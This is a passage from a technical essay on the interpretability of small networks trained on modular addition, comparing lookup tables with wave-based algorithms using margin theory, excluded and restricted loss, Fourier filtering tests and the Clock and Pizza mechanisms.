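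Varma and colleagues used p = 113 for all their modular tasks, so their experiments do not show where this happens. We can use the margin theorem to make a rough calculation for networks with squared units. The largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1)). Morwani and colleagues' table network, with its weights in the best proportions, has a margin of 2 / (3√3 × p²) at the same norm. We can improve the table for addition by subtracting each weight vector's average from it. This doesn't change which answer wins or by how much, because every answer occurs once in each row and column.

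| p | Input pairs | Wave margin ÷ table margin | Wave margin ÷ improved table margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 23 | 529 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 113 | 12,769 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Waves never do worse than these tables, but their advantage shrinks quickly as p falls. Because the margin grows with the cube of the weight norm, the improved table needs almost twice the waves' norm to reach the same margin at p = 113, but only about 12% more at p = 5. The difference at p = 5 is small enough that the random starting weights or the speed at which each circuit forms could easily decide which one the network learns.

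At p = 3, the improved table and the wave network are the same. Three numbers allow only one frequency, and any three weights that average to zero form a wave of that frequency. A unit dedicated to a single pair therefore has the weights the theorem describes. For the smallest tasks, finding waves in the weights is not evidence against a table. This calculation covers only one kind of network and one weight norm, and the crossover between the table and the wave network could occur at a different p in a transformer.

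### Frequencies learned one at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explained how waves could form on the complete table without weight decay. They studied networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights and learn by gradient descent. At first all the units are *dormant*, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

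1. Each dormant unit turns towards the pattern that would best reduce the remaining error. The first to grow large enough becomes active.
2. The active units adjust together until they have reduced the error as far as they can. The dormant units then start on what remains.

The loss falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. For addition, Kunin and colleagues used units that square their input and trained on all p² pairs (a, b). They represented each number by shifting a fixed list of p values, called a template, by that many places. The network had to output the template shifted by a + b. One-hot vectors are the special case in which the template contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

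A dormant unit provably turns towards the strongest frequency in the template. Once a group of units has learned that frequency, the next group turns to the strongest one left, and six units are enough for each. The estimated minimum wait for the next frequency grows with the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long. In a test at p = 20, a network with 18 units trained on a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves in that order, closely following the prediction.

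In a one-hot vector, every frequency is equally strong, so the theory does not predict an order. The random starting weights presumably determine the order, as He and colleagues found for the frequencies within each unit. The quantity that dormant units maximise contains the same product of three coefficients as the proof by Morwani and colleagues, so single-frequency units are favoured both at the start of training from small weights and at the optimum.

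Large starting weights could lead to a different result. Networks that start with them can fit their training pairs while staying in the kernel regime, where the work of Mohamadi and colleagues suggests that they generalise poorly. Trained on a complete grid, these networks would score 100%, and without weight decay they might change little afterwards. This would be a natural place to look for a network that stores the whole table.

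Training on the complete grid is still unusual. He et al. did so in most of their experiments because it made training more stable and the results easier to interpret, but they used a 75% split to study grokking. Wang et al. used the complete grid to check their equations but otherwise describe a setup that holds out 20% of the pairs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) trains on a sample and records the activity of the hidden units on all p² pairs only to measure what the network has learned.

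### Leave-one-out scores

An experimenter can ask whether a network would have got a pair right without training on it. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made this a measure of memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). The memorisation score of a training example is

P(correct after training on everything) − P(correct after training on everything else),

where the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. A score near 1 means that networks get the example right only if they have seen it. The corrupted equations of Power and colleagues would score near 1, because nothing in the other equations implies their wrong answers.

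The test requires retraining, since the second probability is for networks trained without the example. For the grid at p = 113, an exact calculation would take 12,769 training runs for each seed. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later reduced the computation needed for image datasets by training thousands of networks on random subsets and comparing the networks trained with an example to those trained without it.

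For addition, removing a single pair is too weak a test. If a network stored all the answers in a table that uses a + b = b + a, every pair of two different numbers would still score close to 0, because the network could look up the reversed pair. The experimenter has to remove both orders together, and preferably some neighbouring pairs with the same sum.

Like other held-out tests, the score describes a training recipe, not a particular network. Even if the score is near 0, the original network was trained on the pair and may still have stored its answer.

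### Retraining the original network

An experimenter can also continue training the original network on fewer pairs, as Varma and colleagues did. If the network then gets the dropped pairs wrong, that doesn't show it had stored their answers, because a network that has learned the rule also gets them wrong when the subset is small enough. If it still gets them right, it may have known the rule already, or it may have begun with a table and learned the rule from the remaining pairs.

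Accuracy is also a poor guide early in retraining. In the hand-built table network, no remaining pair activates the units for the dropped pairs, so only weight decay changes those units. If weight decay shrinks all their weights and constants alike, the correct answer keeps the highest score even as that score falls towards zero. At the reference settings, the score would fall to about 0.25% of its original size after 3,000 steps. The loss on the dropped pairs would be close to that of guessing, but the accuracy would still be 100%. In the circle network, the remaining pairs use the same units as the dropped ones, so training on them would also maintain the dropped pairs' scores. The experimenter should therefore track the loss as well as the accuracy.

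The different thresholds Varma and colleagues found suggest a stricter test at p = 113. Networks that had seen the whole grid kept most of their answers when retrained on about 1,000 pairs, while networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs often needed millions of epochs to generalise. The test would retrain a full-coverage network on 1,500 pairs for 100,000 epochs. Weight decay would reduce any unused table entries to practically nothing, and a network without the rule would probably not have time to learn it. If the network still answered the other 11,269 pairs correctly with a low loss, it almost certainly had the rule before retraining.

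A control would make this more convincing, because a network that starts from a table might learn the rule faster than one that starts from random weights. The experimenter could train a second network on a complete grid of random answers, which it can only memorize, and then retrain it on the same 1,500 addition pairs. If that network failed on the dropped pairs and the original succeeded, retraining alone could not explain the success. If the original failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the critical size varies between seeds and some networks might lose a rule even with 1,500 pairs.

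## Measures that track an algorithm forming during training

Researchers can't tell from accuracy on the training pairs whether a network changed its method during training, so they look for a *progress measure*, a quantity that changes smoothly during training and predicts a sudden change in performance. Nanda and colleagues obtained two such measures by removing waves from the reference transformer's logits at checkpoints throughout training, as they had done with the finished network.

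### Restricted and excluded loss

We can split the logit for answer c on the pair (a, b) into three parts:

z(a, b, c) = m(c) + Σₖ Wₖ(a + b, c) + R(a, b, c).

Here m is a constant for each answer, Wₖ is a wave of frequency k in a + b, for k from 1 to 56, and R contains everything that depends on a and b in some other way.

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits are m(c) plus the waves Wₖ of the reference transformer's five key frequencies. Everything else is deleted.
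- *Excluded loss* is the loss when the logits are z(a, b, c) minus those five waves. Everything else stays.

Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs. In defining restricted loss, they don't specify which pairs to use, but they compare it with the test loss. Splitting the logits requires running the network on all 12,769 pairs, because each wave's strength is an average over the whole grid, but it doesn't require the correct answers to the held-out pairs.

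Excluded loss relies on the idea that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five should hardly affect them, while an algorithm that uses those five fails without them. The lookup table whose scores we filtered earlier is hardly affected: if its right answers lead by 20 before the deletion, they still lead by more than 16 afterwards. Restricted loss is less informative, because a lookup table can also give the right answers when only those five frequencies are kept.

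### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of the reference transformer into three phases, followed by a stable one:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

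At epoch 1,400 the network could answer its training pairs without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs it came to depend on them, although the training and test losses barely moved. The sum of the squared weights fell during this phase and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came during cleanup, after the network had formed its wave mechanism. On a held-out pair, the waves raise the logit of the right answer, but what remains of the memorised solution adds unrelated logits, and the answer stays wrong until the waves outweigh this interference. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that removing the interference by keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy during training.

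Nanda and colleagues found the same phases with four other random seeds, though circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The measures don't predict when the jump will happen, and the researchers say they lack a theory that would.

Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Excluded loss can be computed without them by deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss. Nanda and colleagues report that plots of this version look broadly similar. It still assumes that the network uses waves, but it doesn't require knowing which ones.

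### Sparsity of the waves

Other measures use only the weights. Nanda and colleagues tracked how unequal the strengths of the frequencies were in the embedding and in the matrix that produces the logits, using the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates. Five equally strong frequencies out of 56, with the others absent, would give 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. In the reference run the coefficient stayed fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply during cleanup, so it gives less warning than excluded loss.

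In 2024, Hiroki Furuta and colleagues proposed two measures for comparing networks trained on different modular operations. *Fourier frequency density* is the share of frequencies that are strong relative to the strongest one, and the *Fourier coefficient ratio* compares the cosine and sine parts of each frequency.

A researcher can calculate any of these measures when training covers every pair. But low sparsity doesn't show that a network has learned a lookup table, since the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout generalised without sparse embeddings.

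### Rebuilding a network from its waves

Swaroop tested for an algorithm at the moment of memorisation by building a new network out of the old one. The original networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Their input weights turned out to be close to square waves, which jump between two levels, instead of smooth cosines. The rebuilding has three steps:

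1. For each hidden unit, find the strongest frequency in its input weights for a.
2. Record the phases of the strongest waves in its input weights for a, its input weights for b and its output weights.
3. Replace the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with a perfect cosine, using that frequency and those phases. Set every amplitude to 1 and every bias to 0.

When the original networks had just memorised the training data, they still got every held-out pair wrong, but the rebuilt ones got 85.2% right on average. In another experiment, Swaroop corrupted 30% of the training answers. The fully trained networks then scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, and their rebuilt versions scored 95.8%. Applying the same steps to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, so the method alone does not produce addition.

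Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the same steps would also turn a lookup table into an algorithm for addition. In the hand-built table network, the unit for (i, j) has three one-hot weight vectors, with their 1s at positions i, j and i + j. At any frequency, the phase of a one-hot vector is proportional to the position of the 1, so the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, as the wave algorithm requires. All frequencies in a one-hot vector are equally strong, so suppose we choose one at random for each unit. A table of the roughly 2,800 training answers would then become about 2,800 wave units with matching phases. Swaroop found that 512 such units, built from scratch, were more than 99.9% accurate.

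The original table would get every held-out pair wrong, but its rebuilt version would get nearly all of them right. A high score after rebuilding therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to work out the rule, not that the network uses it. Any long list of correct sums also contains that information.

The effect was smaller when Swaroop kept the trained amplitudes and biases instead of resetting them. Networks rebuilt from the moment of memorisation then scored between 37% and 63%, depending on how many answers were corrupt, compared with 67% to 86% after resetting. Part of the original result therefore came from the reset correcting features of the weights that training had not yet fixed.

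### Addition energy

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, from October 2026, introduces a measure that doesn't require choosing frequencies. It asks how much of the hidden units' activity depends only on a + b modulo p. These patterns, with their averages subtracted, form the *addition family*. To calculate the share:

1. Run the network on all p² pairs and record the output of every hidden unit.
2. For each unit, average its output over the p pairs that have the same answer.
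3. Add up the variances of these averages over all units, and divide by the summed variances of the original outputs.

The result is 1 if every unit responds only to the answer and 0 if the averages are all the same. Grid patterns with an average of zero form a space of p² − 1 dimensions, and the addition family occupies p − 1 of them. A randomly chosen pattern therefore has an expected share of (p − 1)/(p² − 1) = 1/(p + 1), which is about 0.009 at p = 113. This is a geometric reference value, not a prediction for a network with random starting weights.

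In the hand-built networks, a table unit is active on only one pair. Its average is 1/p for one answer and 0 for the others, so its share is exactly 1/(p + 1). A unit in Gromov's formula has a share of 2/5, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The main unit of the counting network outputs the ordinary sum, whose average is the same for every answer modulo p. Its share is therefore 0, lower than a table unit's.

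| Hidden layer | Share in the addition family at p = 5 |
|---|---|
| Random pattern (expected) | 0.167 |
| Table network | 0.167 |
| Counting network | 0.051 |
| Gromov's wave units | 0.400 |

The counting network uses an algorithm but has a smaller share than the table, so a low share is not evidence for a table. A high share can also be misleading if we measure it too close to the output. If a network looks up every pair in its first hidden layer and has one unit for each answer in its second, the second layer has a share of 1 even though the network is a table.

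In the main experiment, 20 networks with one hidden layer trained on 80% of the pairs for p = 31. Each update had a fixed length, so the weights could keep moving even when the loss did not. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window fixed before these runs began, every network kept 100% training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The share in the addition family rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115. A pure table at this modulus would have a share of 1/32, or about 0.031. The hidden layer comes before the answer, so the rise is reasonable evidence that the hidden units moved away from storing single pairs.

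In a second check on the same runs, a separate output layer was fitted to the hidden units' activity on the training pairs alone. In every run, this layer first scored 90% on held-out pairs at update 6,500, while the network itself took 9,631 to 11,665 updates, so the hidden units could support correct answers before the network's own output layer produced them.

In one-layer transformers at p = 113, the share rose by about 0.8, but this was measured just before the final logits, where a lookup table could also have a high share. There, the refitted output layer lagged behind the network, apparently because it gave all 56 frequencies equal weight. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies, judged from the training pairs, it led the network by a median of about 700 updates. Restricting the network's own logits to those eight helped about as much. These results support Nanda and colleagues'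 picture of a rule hidden by memorised noise, and the frequencies were not taken from the finished network.

### Using the measures without held-out pairs

| Measure | Needs held-out pairs? | Needs a known algorithm? | With full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Only to compare it with test loss | Yes, waves and their frequencies | Computable, but a table can pass |
| Excluded loss | No | Yes, though we can search over frequencies | Computable, and it stays low for a table |
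| Sparsity of frequencies | No | Yes, the right order of the numbers | Computable from the weights |
| Rebuilding from waves | Yes, as Swaroop used it | Yes | Computable, but a table can pass |
| Share in the addition family | No | No, only the correct answers | Computable, but ambiguous |
| Refitted output layer | Yes | No | Cannot show generalisation |

Excluded loss is the most useful of these for a network trained on the whole grid. If it is high, the network needs a few particular frequencies to answer correctly, which a lookup table would not. If it is low, the network may have stored a table or spread a rule over many frequencies.

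### Whether the history is evidence about the final network

If excluded loss falls and later rises while training accuracy stays at 100%, the final network doesn't necessarily compute a rule, even if it seems to have abandoned a lookup table.

An accurate network does not always fail when the key frequencies are removed. The same network passed this test at epoch 1,400 and failed it later, although with those frequencies intact it answered its training pairs perfectly both times. The test can therefore distinguish between two ways of answering the same questions.

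The training history adds less to what we know about the final method. A copy of the final weights, typed in by hand, would compute exactly the same thing without having any history, and Gromov's formula gives a network that adds with waves and was never trained. The history helps us understand the final method only because we don't fully understand the final weights.

A network that changes mechanism does not necessarily end up with a rule. It could replace a full table with a smaller one that uses a + b = b + a, and weight decay would favor this too. To rule out a smaller table, we have to examine the new mechanism itself. We also have to check that the old one has gone, since networks trained on corrupted answers can keep both a rule and a list of exceptions. The rise in excluded loss is direct evidence that it has gone, because Nanda and colleagues computed this loss on the training pairs,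 where a leftover table would still give correct answers.

A network that trains on every pair might never go through a separate memorisation phase, since networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay. An experimenter could still compute excluded loss at every checkpoint, both for this network and for a second one trained on a complete grid of random answers. The second network can only memorise, so its excluded loss should stay low. If it rose, the measure would be unreliable in this setting.

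### Is grokking an artefact of the settings?

A common objection is that grokking appears only when experimenters choose the settings to produce it. The results of Nanda and colleagues give this some support. All the networks in this table are one-layer transformers:

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 1 | Never generalised |
| 53 | 30% | 5 | Grokked |
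| 113 | 10–20% | 1 | Did not generalise in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30–50% | 1 | Grokked |
| 113 | 60% or more | 1 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 5–10% | 1 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 20% | 1 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 30% | Six values from 0.3 to 8 | Generalised immediately |

None of the settings tried at p = 401 produced a delay. The results in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also depend on the settings. Deeper networks met the paper's combined criterion at p = 31, but none did with a modulus of 23, a width of 512, or a different update rule. With the different update rule, the networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling as they did so.

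These results show that the delay is fragile, but not that the algorithm is. Nanda and colleagues found that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the wave algorithm, whether or not it grokked. Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency predicts a delay only in a limited range of settings.

The delay is still useful to experimenters because it separates changes that would otherwise happen at the same time. But the evidence from the three phases comes from settings that produce them, so we can't assume that a network trained on the whole grid goes through the same phases.

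The two teams may disagree about p = 53. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a table of so few answers needs little weight, so it takes stronger weight decay to make the network prefer the rule. But Varma and colleagues found the same threshold for ungrokking at every weight decay they tried. Both sets of results make sense if stronger weight decay mainly speeds up the change from one circuit to the other. If so, the networks that failed to generalise with a weight decay of 1 might have done so with more training, which an experimenter could test.

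## A lookup table that passes Fourier tests

Several of the tests described so far delete some of the waves in a network's outputs and check whether the answers are still right. Janati and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a lookup table in August 2026, and it passed most of them.

### Six families of waves

The grid for p = 113 has 12,769 possible waves, one for each ka + lb with k and l from 0 to 112. Janati and colleagues sorted them into six families. The addition family contains the 112 waves with nonzero k = l, which depend only on a + b. The subtraction family contains the 112 waves that depend only on a − b. A third family contains the waves that depend only on a, and a fourth contains those that depend only on b. The fifth contains just the constant, and the sixth contains the remaining 12,320 waves.

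They applied two tests to the list of 128 numbers that the final matrix turns into logits. The *sufficiency test* keeps only one family and the constant, and the *ablation test* deletes only one family. They ran both tests on 43 checkpoints of networks that had learned addition, trained with five seeds and three methods. The table shows average accuracy over all 12,769 pairs.

| Family | Only this family kept | Only this family deleted |
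|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 1.71% |
| Subtraction | 0.88% | 99.61% |
| a only | 0.88% | 99.85% |
| b only | 0.88% | 99.85% |
| Everything else | 3.28% | 99.99% |

In networks trained on subtraction instead, the subtraction family gave 100% accuracy and the addition family performed at chance. These results don't prove that the networks compute with waves, because a lookup table can also pass Fourier tests.

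### The filter is an average over pairs with the same answer

Keeping only the addition family has a simple effect, which we can derive in three steps:

1. Take a wave in ka + lb, raise a by t and lower b by t. The sum a + b stays the same, and the angle of the wave changes by (k − l)t/p of a full turn.
2. If k = l, the angle doesn't change for any t. Averaging the wave over all p values of t therefore leaves it as it was.
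3. If k and l differ, the p values of t spread the angle evenly around the circle. The cosines of evenly spaced angles add up to zero, so averaging deletes the wave.

Averaging over t therefore keeps and deletes exactly the same waves as the filter. For any function h on the grid,

filtered h(a, b) = (1/p) × Σₜ h(a + t, b − t), with t from 0 to p − 1.

The p pairs in this sum are all the pairs with the same answer as (a, b), so the filter replaces a network's output on each pair with its average output over that group. Choosing the waves with k = l groups the pairs by answer, which builds the rule for addition into the filter even though nobody gives it the correct answers. The final matrix is linear, so averaging the 128 numbers before it has the same effect as averaging the logits after it.

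At p = 5, consider a table that has stored only the five sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. It gives a score of 1 to the right answer on those pairs, and a score of 0 to every answer on the other 20. It has no entry for 3 + 4, but the filter averages its scores over the five pairs that add up to 2:

| Pair | Score for answer 2 | Score for each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0 |
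| 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 + 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 + 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 |

The filtered table answers 2 to all five questions. The same happens for the other four answers, so a table that can only add zero gets all 25 questions right after filtering.

### The table at p = 113

Janati and colleagues built tables from the same five random splits they had used to train their networks. Each table stored 3,830 training answers and gave every possible answer a score of 0 on the 8,939 held-out pairs. With all scores tied, the program picked the lowest number, 0, so it was right only on pairs that add up to 0. The tables each got between 68 and 81 held-out pairs right, or 0.76% to 0.91%.

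After filtering, all five tables got every held-out pair right. This requires only that a table store at least one pair for each answer, and the chance that a random split of this size leaves an answer without one is below 3 in 10¹⁶. The tables also reached 100% on subtraction with the corresponding filter.

A stricter test keeps only a few frequencies, as the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues does. The plain table does worse on this test because some answers have more stored pairs than others. Suppose we keep only frequency 14 and the constant, and the training set contains 34 pairs with the answer 7 and 35 with the answer 15. The answers 7 and 15 are adjacent on the circle for frequency 14. For a question whose answer is 7, the filtered scores are proportional to 34 × (1 + 2) = 102 for 7 and 35 × (1 + 2 × 0.998) ≈ 104.9 for 15, so the table answers 15.

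Janati and colleagues fixed this by dividing each stored score by the number of training pairs with that answer. With this *count-normalised table*, keeping the constant and any single frequency k gives answer c a score proportional to

1 + 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is the score that the wave algorithm computes, plus a constant, and it is highest at the right answer for every k. The count-normalised table was 100% accurate with each of the 56 frequencies on all five splits. A table with no entry for 70% of the grid can therefore be perfectly accurate using only one frequency.

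They also changed the waves in the addition family to see how much the details mattered. The table below gives the accuracy of the filtered outputs after each change. For the lookup tables, this is the accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Change | Trained networks | Plain table | Count-normalised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the waves to other frequencies | 2.64% | 3.07% | 3.16% |
| Shift each wave by a random phase | 0.19% | 1.08% | 0% |
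| Shift each wave differently in each output | 0.78% | 0.94% | 0.89% |

Scrambling the waves of any set of correct scores produces wrong answers, so the lookup tables collapse in the same way as the trained networks. The networks' collapse therefore doesn't show that they depend on precisely tuned waves.

Amplifying the waves doesn't distinguish a table from an algorithm either. One four-layer network learned addition, but its accuracy later fell to 45.85%. When Janati and colleagues multiplied its addition waves by 2.55, accuracy rose to at least 95%, and multiplying them by 6 raised it to 99.91%. This shows that the waves favoured the right answers but the rest of the network's activity outweighed them. Amplification would also correct the table's answers on held-out pairs. On these pairs, the table's addition waves favour the right answer and its other waves cancel them exactly, so multiplying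 the addition waves by any number above 1 gives the right answer the highest score.

### A trained network that had not yet generalised

The same effect appears in a network trained with AdamW. At step 3,000 it got 0.30% of the held-out pairs right, while its filtered outputs were right on 95.14% of the whole grid. The lookup table shows that a network could produce this result by only memorising its training pairs, so the result doesn't establish that this network had already learned addition, hidden by memorised answers. About 34 of the 113 pairs in each group are training pairs with strong, correct scores, while the errors on the other 79 partly cancel.

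Janati and colleagues also followed the accuracy that the five strongest frequencies give by themselves, and the addition family's share of the variation in the 128 numbers:

| Step | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with the five strongest frequencies | Share in the addition family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.30% | 4.91% | 1.05% |
| 20,000 | 0.29% | 19.48% | 1.66% |
| 30,000 | 2.08% | 70.73% | 11.08% |
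| 37,000 | 100% | 100% | 70.62% |

At step 3,000 the share was barely above the 0.88% expected from a random pattern. At step 30,000, when the network still failed on nearly all held-out pairs, the five strongest frequencies gave 71% accuracy. The network may have been forming a rule that did not yet show in its held-out accuracy, but the plain table scored between 64% and 87% on a similar test. The table's frequencies are all equally strong in theory, so rounding errors decided which five the program ranked highest. With the five lowest frequencies instead, the table scored 24% to 29%.

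Averaging by answer can also produce apparent structure in an untrained network. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) averaged each hidden unit's output over all inputs with the same answer and scored how widely the units shared the same strongest frequency, with 1 meaning that they all did. For the composition of permutations, where a more general kind of component replaces frequencies, the top 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.40, compared with 0.08 for the top 5% of random noise samples. Sivasankar suggests that this happens because an untrained unit's output is roughly one function of the first input multiplied by another function of the second, though he hasn't tested the explanation. He recommends measuring the baseline on untrained networks. Given the results of Janati and colleagues, it also seems worth adding a second baseline from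 a network or table known to have memorised its answers.

Sivasankar also withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that a rise in this measure before grokking was evidence that the network had formed a circuit. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, so anything that changes during memorisation also changes before grokking.

### Tests that still work when 30% of pairs are in training

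The ablation test does distinguish the table from trained networks, but only by its results on the training pairs. When we delete the addition family from the table's scores, the right answer's score on a stored pair falls from 1 to about 0.7, which is still the highest. On a held-out pair it falls from 0 to about −0.3, below all the others. The table therefore still gets all 3,830 training pairs right and every held-out pair wrong, so it is correct on 29.99% of the grid.

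The trained networks averaged 1.71% on the same test, and none of the 43 checkpoints scored above 4.24%, or about 541 pairs. Even if those were all training pairs, the network would have kept only 14% of its training answers. This difference does not appear on held-out pairs, because both the table and the networks fail on them.

In another control, Janati and colleagues averaged each held-out pair's logits only over the other held-out pairs with the same answer. The table's scores on those pairs are all zero, so their average is zero too. They applied this control to five networks trained with Muon, an optimiser under which networks that have generalised can suddenly lose their accuracy. Just before that happened, the networks got between 89.5% and 99.99% of the held-out pairs right, and averaging raised this to between 98.2% and 100%. The networks' outputs on unseen pairs therefore contained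 information about the sum that did not come from averaging in training pairs. Janati and colleagues did not apply this control to the AdamW network at step 3,000, where it would have been informative.

This control needs a further restriction, because a table that also uses a + b = b + a would pass it. Of the roughly 79 held-out pairs with a given answer, about 24 have their reversed pair in training. The table answers those correctly, so the average over held-out pairs points to the right answer. Such a table is less likely to pass the ablation test, because its stored answers cover about 51% of the grid and it would still get those right after ablation.

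A third approach avoids the filter by refitting the output layer on the training pairs. Janati and colleagues did this with networks that had just memorised their training sets, and the refitted layer got 0.02% to 1.12% of the held-out pairs right. When they refitted the layer after the same networks had generalised, it got 99.4% to 100% right.

### A complete table

Janati and colleagues considered only tables of the training pairs in a split. The extension to a table of all 12,769 answers is not in their paper, but it follows from the same average.

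If the table has an entry for every pair, its scores depend only on a + b. All 113 pairs with the same answer have the same scores, so averaging over them changes nothing, and the table's outputs lie entirely inside the addition family, apart from the constant. If we keep only that family, the table is still 100% accurate. If we delete it, only the constant is left, all 113 answers tie, and accuracy falls to chance, including on the training pairs. The complete table gives the same results on both tests as a network that computes with waves.

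We can see the test lose its force as the training fraction grows. Deleting the family lowers the right answer's score on a stored pair by the share of pairs with that answer that are in the table:

| Training fraction | Average lead of the right answer on stored pairs, after ablation | Share of the grid still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | about 68% |
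| 100% | 0 | 0.9% |

The drop between 90% and 99% occurs because, with only 128 pairs held out, the table contains every pair for about a third of the answers, and it loses nearly all of those answers completely.

The share of the outputs in the addition family follows the same pattern. For a plain table's scores, it is about equal to the training fraction, so it is 30% for the tables that Janati and colleagues built and 100% for a complete table. The AdamW network's 70.62% at step 37,000 is more than a plain table of its training pairs would give, but for a network trained on every pair, the same figure would be less than a complete table gives.

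A trained network would probably not store every answer equally strongly, and after ablation only the differences in strength would be left. If the wrong answers all had the same score, the right answer would still score highest on every pair stored more strongly than the average for its sum, which could be about half the grid. The test result would then depend on how evenly the network scores pairs with the same sum. A network that adds with waves can also be uneven, because a wave unit's signal shrinks for some values of a − b, so accuracy above chance would not show that a network uses a lookup table.

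Comparing the network with one trained on a complete grid of random answers could make the test more misleading. In such a grid, pairs with the same sum have unrelated answers, so the addition family contains very little of the table's scores. Deleting the family would leave nearly every memorised answer in place, but it would reduce a table of the true sums to chance accuracy. An experimenter who saw the deletion ruin the addition network and spare the random-answer network might conclude that the addition network had learned an algorithm, although the two could store their answers in exactly the same way.

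### Restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss keeps a few waves in a + b, so it also averages over pairs with the same answer. This filtering improves even a lookup table of the training answers, so a drop in restricted loss before the test loss falls is weaker evidence that a rule is forming than it seems. The rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues measured on the training pairs doesn't have this weakness.

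With full coverage, restricted loss depends mostly on how large the scores are. Suppose a complete table scores the right answer 20 above every other answer. If we keep only the reference transformer's five key frequencies, the table still gets every pair right, but its loss is about 3.1, not far below the 4.7 from guessing. If the gap were 200, the restricted loss would be below 0.03.

Excluded loss can still distinguish a complete table from a network that uses five waves, because the table's scores are spread over 56 frequencies and the test deletes only a few of them. Deleting more frequencies makes the test less informative, and deleting all 56 is the ablation test that every complete table fails. A search for the important frequencies should therefore delete one or a few at a time.

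In this setting, excluded loss measures whether the scores are concentrated in a few frequencies. This is related to the method, but there are exceptions in both directions. A table can store any scores, so one could store the reference transformer's 113 logits for every pair. Its excluded loss would equal the transformer's, although it does no addition. I see no reason why training would produce such a table, so a high excluded loss is still good evidence against an ordinary lookup table. In the other direction, the largest-margin network that Morwani and colleagues described adds with waves but uses all 56 frequencies, so its excluded loss should stay low.

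### Testing the network before a and b meet

The table of stored logits has the same outputs as the transformer on every pair, so no test on outputs alone can be conclusive. Filtering the outputs of the last layer of hidden units gives the same result as filtering the logits, because only linear steps separate the two. (In the reference transformer, the one exception is the side path around the hidden units, which makes almost no difference.) A test can tell us something new if it changes the inputs to the hidden units, before ReLU.

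This is easiest to do in the embedding, where a and b are still separate. If we keep only the constant and the five key frequencies of each number's representation and run the rest of the network as usual, the reference transformer's answers should change very little, because it hardly uses any other frequencies.

A hand-built table network for p = 113 would fail this test. The unit for a pair (i, j) needs a signal of 1 from each number to overcome its threshold of 1. With only five of the 56 frequencies left, the largest signal from each number is 11/113, or about 0.1. The two signals add up to about 0.2, so no unit becomes active and all the answers tie. The test distinguishes the complete table from the wave network even though they give the same answer on every pair.

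A trained lookup table could still pass the Fourier tests by using the five waves to identify a and b and then looking up the answer. To rule this out, we need to know how the hidden units combine the waves of a with the waves of b.

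## Rival explanations of one network, and proofs that help choose

Hidden units can combine the waves of a with the waves of b in more than one way, so ruling out a lookup table does not settle which procedure a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which always gives a and b the same weight. Both learned to answer every held-out pair correctly. A table of the training pairs that also used a + b = b + a would get only about 79% of the held-out pairs right. Both transformers placed the numbers on circles but added them differently.

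### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the wave algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *Clock*. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and attention does part of the multiplication it needs. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings before the hidden units process them. It uses a method that Zhong and colleagues call the *Pizza*:

1. Take the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle. Its coordinates are cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).
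2. Double the midpoint's angle, which turns w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b). ReLU units can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
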